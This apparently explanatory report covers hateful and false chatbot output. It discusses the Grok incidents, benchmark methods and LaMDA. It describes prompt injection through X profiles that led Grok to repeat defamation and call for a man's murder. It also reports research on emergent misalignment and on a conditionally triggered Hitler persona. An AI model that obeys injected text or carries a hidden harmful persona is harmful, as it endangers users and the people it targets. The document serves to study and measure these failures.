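In the first episode, which lasted a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. When a baseball podcast's account asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a statistic and then moved on to attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The reply called the genocide claim "debated", but Czopek (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, points out that there is no evidence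 that South Africa organised or sponsored killings of white farmers. That month, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

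Outside experts had already suspected the prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that retraining would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Text placed before every question would explain why even questions about baseball triggered the behavior. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but noted that a botched round of fine-tuning could teach a model to apply a new pattern everywhere. On balance, xAI's account of the May episode fits the evidence well.

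The July episode was worse and followed two separate changes. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt, including one to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and another to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released an update to the software around the model.

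On 8 July, Grok matched a woman in a screenshot to an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in Texas floods "future fascists". Grok added that the surname appeared "every damn time", a phrase used as an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described rounding people up into camps with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. The accusation against the woman was apparently false too. NPR found what seemed to be the video the screenshot came from on TikTok, dated 2021, and the woman in it appeared to have no connection with the account.

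The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Late that Friday the company apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. By running experiments on these instructions, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three lines:

- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
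- Another told it to take in the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

xAI said these lines together led Grok to follow the thread it was answering, including any hate speech there, at the expense of its "core values". The company said the underlying language model was not to blame.

Several experts doubted that Grok's instructions fully explained its hateful output. Before the apology, when suspicion had fallen on the "politically incorrect" line, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* (2025) that he thought a change in training was a likelier cause. Developers normally suppress hate with fine-tuning and an output filter, he said, and depending on one line of a prompt would be "like attaching the wings to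 a plane with duct tape". Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that the result was unsurprising in a model whose training began with unfiltered text from the web. After the apology, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) called xAI's explanation flimsy and criticized the company for disclosing little about its training data or how it controls the model.

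xAI's explanation fits the timing. It also fits many of the posts, since neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok, which had been instructed to match their tone. It fits less well with the unprompted Nazi references that Engadget reported. The three lines also don't mention Jews or Hitler. They could make Grok less restrained, but the antisemitism had to come from the threads or from the training text, which included posts on X. So xAI may well have found the trigger, but Messing and Hall were asking why a few careless sentences were enough to have this effect.

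The "politically incorrect" line was probably not the main cause. The company removed it on 8 July, but The Decoder found a nearly identical line in the revised prompt, with an added requirement for empirical evidence.

### Grok in 2026

In early March 2026, X users started asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. It answered with racist, profane posts about Islam and Hinduism, according to the Sky News report *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026). It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them, according to Vibe 107.6 (2026). When an account with the branding of the Glasgow football club Celtic told Grok "don't hold back" about the club's rivals, Rangers, it blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox disaster.

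An X executive told British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. X deleted the posts that journalists had flagged, and Grok stopped answering some requests for vulgar comments, but Sky News (2026) found no announcement of changes to Grok's safeguards.

Users got these posts simply by asking Grok for abuse, with no need for a hostile thread or a faulty update. Their requests made Grok less restrained, much as xAI's own instructions had the previous July. Refusal training and output filters should have stopped the abuse but failed.

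In August, users wrote false and defamatory claims about Musk into their X profiles, and Grok repeated them in public and called for his murder, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Engineers call it prompt injection when someone hides instructions or claims in text that the software passes to the model. The posts were abusive but not hateful content in the strict sense, because they targeted one man rather than a religious or ethnic group. The same method could produce hateful content just as easily. Anyone who builds a chatbot for a public platform should assume that strangers control every profile, username and retrieved post that enters the context window.

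### Fine-tuning that changes the model's character

A change in training, Messing's alternative explanation for July 2025, can have effects that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model praised dictators and recommended crimes.

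To measure the effect, the researchers had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment (roughly, freedom from harmful intent). They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent, which excluded gibberish. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

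Other groups have since produced the effect in many ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on the bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank". They also got the effect by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, without giving it example answers to copy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured rates of 17–35% in four smaller open models after fine-tuning them on subtly harmful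 answers about medicine, law or security. Fine-tuning on good answers in the same fields left the rate below 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues attribute hateful output from models fine-tuned on bad advice to the characters, including villains, that a model learns during pretraining. The model can predict the bad advice better by writing as a bad character. Fine-tuning strengthens that character, and the model then also writes whatever else such a character would say.

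They tested the idea by splitting GPT-4o's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on toxic speech by disreputable characters in web text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and weakening it in the badly fine-tuned versions reduced misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. Strengthening one of them was enough to make 62% of a model's answers misaligned.

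The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests a link with the first cause, because the web text that contains slurs also contains characters who use them. But fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing seems to matter.

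A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training on a narrow task changes parameters that happen to affect other behaviour too, with broad misalignment as a side effect. Nadaf tested the two explanations on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a structure related to character that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this structure throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect.

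This favours the persona account, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less surprising that the broad kind never appeared. The security-course result also did not hold up on this model, where flawed code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers without the security-course framing and 4.5–8.0% with it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open because supporters of each account have used different models, data and training methods.

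These percentages count every kind of misaligned answer, not just hateful ones, so a suggestion to rob a bank counts as much as praise for a dictator. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a test that scores eight behaviours separately, including abusive content and discrimination. Across eight models and thirteen sets of training data, they found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A builder who knows only that a model is "20% misaligned" still has to check whether it attacks people for their religion.

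A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without checking them risks making the model misaligned. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers used for training were wrong, though with code, 75% of the examples had to be flawed. The sign of this problem is that a newly fine-tuned version gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects when the conversation contains no hostile text. The damage can be easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the model trained on flawed code back to 0.1% misaligned answers.

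Hateful behavior can also be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models whose fine-tuning data led them to take on the persona of Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying, hoping the model would associate the persona with that instruction. With no system prompt, the persona disappeared in nine runs out of ten. With some other system prompts, it returned nearly 100% of the time. A model that passes a test without a system prompt can therefore still fail once an operator adds one.

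### Disagreement over what is hateful

People often disagree about whether a remark is hateful. LBC (2026) reported that when users complained about the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that the post "doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law" because the law concerns characteristics such as race and religion, not support for a football club. Grok is not a legal authority, but the distinction matters to anyone writing a policy, because rules that cover only protected characteristics could let through posts that the British government called "sickening and irresponsible".

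Experienced raters disagree too. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists, each with more than five years' experience with harmful content, label 491 web pages independently. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable, but they still disagreed on a fair number of pages. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's identity influenced what they saw as hate speech.

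Classifiers also make errors, some of which affect the people whom hate targets. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers give overly high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and to text in African American English. A developer who trains a chatbot to keep its toxicity score down may therefore teach it to avoid talking about gay people.

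The same words can also be abuse in one place and reporting or history in another. Mendu and colleagues traced many of their labelling errors on hate and violence to pages that only reported somebody else's hateful statement. If a visitor asks the tourist office's chatbot what vandals painted on the Mill Road mosque, an accurate answer may have to quote the graffiti. The same sentence would be abuse if the chatbot produced it in reply to a question about parking. A filter that checks the answer without seeing the question cannot tell these cases apart.

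## Measuring false and hateful answers

No single test measures how often a chatbot gives bad answers. Each public benchmark measures one kind of failure, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another. The tourist office's chatbot answers mostly from the office's own pages, so whether it sticks to the page in its context window matters more than how many obscure facts its model has memorised. A quiz app with no search engine depends more on what its model has memorised.

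### Questions from memory

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows without giving it documents or a search engine. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and most are hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Before each question, the model is told that abstaining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

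Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply stating that the tested model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

The benchmark produces accuracy, the hallucination rate (as before, wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) and a net score. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues adapted it from a suggestion by Wei and colleagues (2024) and set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a correct one.

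A model that always abstained would get a net score of zero. In 2025 that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which the testing company launched in October, the best model scores 54. The real improvement is larger than these two numbers suggest, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions and on those the company keeps private were almost identical, which is good evidence that models haven't simply memorised the public ones.

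### Why the three figures rank models differently

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. It abstained or was partly correct on the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully correct, was 22/(22 + 10), or about 69%.

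Gemini 4 Argon reached nearly the same net score very differently. It answered about 48% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and abstained or was partly correct on the other 50%. Its hallucination rate was therefore 2/(2 + 50), or about 4%, the lowest of any model.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share of questions it answered correctly, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so it answered about 58.5% of the questions correctly and about 4.5% incorrectly.

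| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5% | 4.5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable ranks first on accuracy because that measure doesn't penalize wrong answers, which also encourages guessing. Argon ranks first on hallucination rate, but that rate doesn't reflect how much a model knows. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, the same as a model that got all 100 wrong.

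In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. That weighting is arbitrary, and a builder can choose another. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, Fable scores 68 − 22L, Carbon 58.5 − 4.5L and Argon 48 − 2L. Fable scores highest if L is below about 0.5, Carbon if L is between about 0.5 and 4, and Argon if L is higher. Fable therefore looks like the best choice for brainstorming quiz questions that somebody will check anyway, but the worst for drug doses, where a wrong answer could be far worse than none.

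Published rates also depend on the exact model and settings. For example, Artificial Analysis reported 11% for Carbon, well above the 4.2% that Voss reported in November.

Epoch AI, a research group, tries to stop models from abstaining at all. It runs SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. Google made the set from OpenAI's older SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, models used to differ widely in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. A low score could therefore mean either that a model didn't know the answers or that it was too cautious to give them.

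In August 2026 Epoch therefore started telling models that the test was a guessing game with "no penalty for being wrong". The models it retested had declined to answer 15% of questions on average, and this fell to under 1%. The new scores are a cleaner measure of knowledge, but they don't measure whether a model admits ignorance. Epoch retired its earlier scores, which shouldn't be mixed with the new ones. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports results of the older kind, with accuracy rising from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

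### Sticking to a supplied text

A chatbot that answers from documents needs to be tested for faithfulness to them. The best-known test comes from Vectara, a company that sells search software to businesses. The model summarizes an article, and a detector called HHEM rates from 0 to 1 how well the article supports the summary. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The articles are private. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports more than 7,700 of them, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words.

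Vectara's "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries that fail, so it isn't comparable to the figures from AA-Omniscience. Even a true detail can make a summary fail if the article doesn't contain it. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists May scores of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku is the small, cheap model in the Claude family, yet its summaries failed less often than those of Opus 4.7, a much stronger and more expensive model.

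A model can do well on such a test by writing very little, or by copying sentences from the article. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, addresses the first problem. Its first version had 1,719 examples, each combining a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which uses two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, as judges. A reply passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a long answer fails if it contains one invented detail. The judges also reject replies that avoid the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might write that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall.

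Cheng and colleagues gave the same models a separate set of trivia questions to answer from memory. The December 2025 results show that a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at the other.

| Model | Correct from memory | Accurate from a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |

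Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly from memory than its predecessor, but it was less faithful to documents by more than the margin of error, which was about two points on each score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, answered less than half as many memory questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro and was about equally faithful. The tourist office could reasonably have chosen Flash, but if it had ranked the models by general knowledge, it would have chosen the more expensive one. Newer models have since scored higher on the memory questions. In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

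### Long conversations and repeated questions

All of these tests end after one reply. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, continues the conversation, because a mistake in an early reply can spread to later ones. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code, and requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. The judging software then finds each cited source on the web and checks whether its text supports the claim. This catches citations of real sources that don't support the claim, which a check for dead links would miss. In the original results, even the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. The questions are deliberately hard, so this figure isn't an estimate for everyday use.

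A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on different days. The fact-checkers at Full Fact test for this by asking several chatbots the same 22 questions every day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, they did so for ten weeks. People, rather than a model, graded the replies on five criteria:

- factuality
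- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation

The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current. Several described rules for one part of the UK as though they applied throughout the country, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model's answer became incoherent.

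Repeating a test makes occasional errors much easier to catch. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random. A single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Over 70 days, the chance of missing it every time is 0.9⁷⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But the benchmark has only 22 questions, which cover a tiny part of what people ask. A chatbot can also be perfectly consistent while giving the same wrong answer every day. The tourist office could easily use the same method by putting its 20 most common questions to its chatbot every morning.

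### Scoring hateful content

Because hateful content has no answer key, the usual method is to collect many of a chatbot's replies, run them through a toxicity classifier and count those that score above some threshold. Developers train the classifier on comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. Its score therefore estimates how readers would react to a text, which differs from whether the text attacks people for their religion or race. A string of swear words about the weather may score high, while a polite paragraph arguing that Muslims should not be allowed to own houses may score low.

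Classifiers' errors on dialect and quotation don't cancel out over a large sample. A chatbot may look more abusive than others because it serves many speakers of African American English or because it often has to quote abuse. Before relying on a classifier, a builder can check for both problems by having it score a few hundred harmless replies in the relevant dialects and a few hundred that quote abuse in order to report it.

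Much of the research on toxicity, including the work by Gehman and colleagues, relies on one classifier, Google's Perspective API. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026. Anyone using it to track a chatbot over time will need a replacement, whose scores will not be interchangeable with Perspective's. They can still compare old and new results if they save the chatbot's replies as well as the scores, then run the old replies through the new classifier.

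The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and Grok in more than 25,000 chats for its AI Index of January 2026. The prompts covered anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism. Some were survey questions that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Others ran over several turns, or supplied a document or image with hateful content and asked the model to work with it. The ADL scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised and countered the harmful material. Claude came first with 80 and Grok last with 21. Grok was fairly good at rejecting anti-Jewish statements in the survey questions but failed badly at summarising documents, so a test with survey questions alone would have overstated its performance.

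A model loses points for failing to challenge a claim in the prompt as well as for hateful answers, so Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. The prompts were also meant to provoke, so the results don't measure how often a model is antisemitic in ordinary use.

The main objection to the index is that the ADL treats much anti-Zionism as a form of antisemitism. Its critics, including some Jewish groups, say that opposition to Zionism is a political position that a model should be able to present fairly. They argue that part of the index therefore measures agreement with the ADL. The separate scores for anti-Jewish claims avoid most of this dispute, but they cover only one target of hate. A builder would need other tests for abuse of Muslims, gay people or anyone else.

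### Why rare failures need large samples

Suppose a team tests a chatbot 3,000 times and finds no hateful answers. If the true rate of hateful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The test therefore rules out rates much above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a rate of 0.1% remains possible, and at that rate a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would give about 1,000 hateful ones.

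As a rule, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a chatbot gives fewer than ten hateful answers in a million, a team would need about 300,000 trials with none. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but they don't show how the chatbot would answer other prompts.

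At this scale no team can read every answer, and classifiers have trouble with rare events. Suppose 100 answers in a million are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 hateful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones. A team that reported the number of flagged answers would overstate the number of hateful ones about a hundredfold. People have to read a sample of the flagged answers and also some of the others, which include the ten hateful answers the classifier missed.

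A more efficient method is to test where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of real conversations are hostile, and the chatbot gives a hateful answer in 2% of those and never elsewhere. The overall rate is then 0.02%. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain 0.6 hateful answers on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. A sample of 3,000 hostile conversations would contain about 60. The team can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the 2% by the share of hostile conversations in its own logs. That estimate can become outdated overnight if a public chatbot attracts many hostile users and the share jumps.

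### Errors in the grading

Most of these benchmarks use a model to grade the answers, and the graders are less accurate than the scores' decimal places imply. Cheng and colleagues compared the two FACTS Grounding judges with human graders on 320 answers. GPT-5 agreed with the human graders on 72% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 76%. The human graders had marked 252 of the 320 answers as grounded, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with them on 79%.

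That judge would have caught no errors, so the researchers chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad answers. Their figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but wrongly failed 69 good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42.

If the judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose every answer was grounded would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.2%, might then have a true score of around 90%. This estimate is rough because error rates probably vary with the model being graded, but it is a reason to use these scores to rank models, not to estimate the share of answers a user can trust.

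Judge models may also favour text like their own. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, to limit this bias. The top four models for grounding still came from those companies, but that may be a coincidence, since two other OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did poorly.

Builders can use human grading to improve the judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Vectara, 2025) addresses the limits of existing detectors with FaithJudge, which gives the judging model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. ("RAG" means answering with retrieved documents.) Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes adjusting a set of judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. A builder who does the same should test the finished judge on expert-graded answers that weren't used in the adjustment, because repeated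 adjustment can fit a judge too closely to particular examples.

Answer keys go out of date as well. If the mosque moves its visits from Sunday to Wednesday and nobody updates the key, a chatbot that has read the new page loses a point and one that relies on last year's page gains one. The FACTS suite reduces this risk in its web-search questions by including only those whose answers three people judged unlikely to change within five years. The test lasts longer as a result, but it leaves out the kind of question on which Full Fact found chatbots out of date. Questions about opening hours, prices and benefit rules need a dated key and someone responsible for checking it.

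Human graders have a different weakness, which is that fluent text can persuade them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study of chatbot misinformation by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". The participants were ordinary users, but paid graders read the same smooth prose, often at the end of a long day of grading, and may start to judge an answer by how well it is written. Thumbs-up ratings are especially prone to this problem, because most people who give them haven't checked the answer. For factual questions, it helps if graders look up the answer before they see the chatbot's reply.

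## An early system that combined the remedies: Google's LaMDA

Google's LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) combined fine-tuning on human ratings, a safety filter and a search tool in one chatbot. It is long out of date, but Google published enough detail to follow a reply from first draft to final answer. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Google pretrained them on 1.56 trillion words, half from conversations on public forums and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. Pretraining the largest version took about 58 days on 1,024 chips, while fine-tuning it took 36 hours on 64 chips.

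### The crowdworkers' ratings

The fine-tuning data came mostly from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. To improve conversation quality, they had 6,400 conversations with the model, and other workers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it could follow almost any statement.

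To provide data on safety, participants held 8,000 conversations with the model. In some they chatted naturally, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in the rest they tried to provoke the model. Three workers then checked each reply against a list of rules. The list bans slurs and comparisons of people to animals, as well as financial advice and conspiracy theories, so "safety" covers much more than hateful content. About 86% of the 48,348 replies passed.

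To improve factual accuracy, workers looked through 4,000 conversations for claims that needed checking. If three of them all knew a claim to be true, they left it unchanged. Otherwise they searched for evidence and rewrote the reply to match it, adding a link if the evidence came from the open web.

Google then turned the quality and safety ratings into text. A training example might contain the question "What's up?", the reply "not much", the word "UNSAFE" and the rating 0. By learning to predict the rating, the model learned to rate replies as well as write them. Rating a reply it had just written took little extra computation because it only had to process a few more tokens.

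### From first draft to final answer

LaMDA produced a reply in five steps:

1. The model generated several candidate replies. Before fine-tuning, it generated 16.
2. It estimated how likely each candidate was to be safe, and the software dropped those below a threshold.
3. It wrote search queries to check the draft's claims. The software passed each query to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and any tool that couldn't read the query returned nothing.
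4. It rewrote the draft using the results, or sent another query. The first word of its output determined whether the text went to the tools or to the user. In the published example, Google capped the number of queries at four.
5. The software ranked the surviving candidates and sent the best one.

The ranking score was 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where P is the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would describe the reply that way. Suppose a dull reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 3.25. A livelier reply with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 3.8 and ranks above it. If the livelier reply's probability of being sensible were only 0.6, it would score 3.2 and rank below the dull one.

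In one example, a user asked for LaMDA's opinion of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply included the claim that Gascoigne had helped inspire the painter Joan Miró. That is very unlikely, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, more than 50 years after Miró's career began. The model searched for the two names together and found no support for the claim. A second search found a page about Gascoigne's earlier work in Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flower arranging, with a link.

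LaMDA did worse in other published conversations. When a user asked how many of 184,624 apples remained after 18,371 were given away, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user reworded the question, it answered six and cited a homework website. In another conversation, it twice resisted the suggestion that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks.

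### What Google measured

Thoppilan and colleagues report four measures that bear on false and harmful answers:

- *Safety* is the share of replies that follow the rules, by the judgement of at least two of three raters. The test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people were trying to provoke the model.
- *Groundedness* is the share of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims raters could support from an authoritative source.
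- *Informativeness* is the share of all replies that contain such supported claims. "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness.
- *Citation accuracy* is the share of replies that link to a source, among those making claims that aren't common knowledge. "Citation rate" would be a better name, since a link counts whether or not the page supports the claim.

The table gives the results as percentages. The "rated" version had the fine-tuning for quality and safety but no tools.

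| Version | Sensible | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2 billion | 76.6 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Base model, 137 billion | 80.2 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Rated, 137 billion | 92.8 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Full LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

### A larger model or more fine-tuning

The paper's best-known conclusion is that making a model larger is enough to improve its conversation, but that safety and groundedness need fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest for safety. Going from 2 to 137 billion parameters reduced unsafe replies only from 15.2% to 12%, while fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model reduced them to 6.2%. It makes sense that size helped so little, because a larger model also matches the abusive parts of its training text better.

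The conclusion is only partly right for groundedness. Size alone raised groundedness by 12.9 points, nearly as much as the 15.3 that fine-tuning added to the largest model. Size raised sensibleness by only 3.6 points. The small fine-tuned model was also less grounded than the large base model, probably because larger models can memorise more obscure facts.

Most of the improvement came before the model had a search tool or any other tools. Fine-tuning for quality and safety accounted for 10 of the 15.3 points. A likely reason is that raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, so ranking by sensibleness already favoured true ones.

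With the tools, the model made more factual claims and could support more of them. The share of replies that contained a claim, calculated by dividing informativeness by groundedness, rose from about 74% to 85%. Citation accuracy reached 65%. But more than a quarter of the full system's factual replies still lacked support, and crowdworkers who could use the same tools did much better.

"Fine-tuning" in these comparisons includes filtering and ranking the candidate responses, so a builder can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from generating better candidates and how much from discarding bad ones.

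Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Fine-tuning improved groundedness mainly on simple factual questions. Participants who tried to provoke the model mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. The raters were all in the United States. The single safety score gives the same weight to a slur as to a stock tip. A model can also be biased without breaking a rule in any one reply, for instance by rarely mentioning women when it discusses chief executives.

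### Searching before writing

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, had already built a dialogue system that searched the internet before replying (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021, *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*). They trained one model to turn the conversation so far into a search query. A second model read five of the resulting documents alongside the conversation and wrote the reply. The training data came from 9,633 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one of whom could use a search engine and did so on about 85% of turns.

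Raters marked 5.3% of this system's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for a similar model without search. With only about 750 replies from each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger improvements were in how often raters found the replies consistent (76.1% against 66.5%) and engaging (81.4% against 69.9%).

LaMDA's searches could fail at different stages. In one conversation, it left the name of a music venue out of its query. In another, it found pages about the rapper Cardi B but wrongly credited Bruno Mars with work on the song "Bodak Yellow", apparently because the two had collaborated on other songs.

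### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, added a long-term memory and a much larger model, with 175 billion parameters. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate safety classifier that checked both the user's message and the draft reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the chatbot changed the subject.

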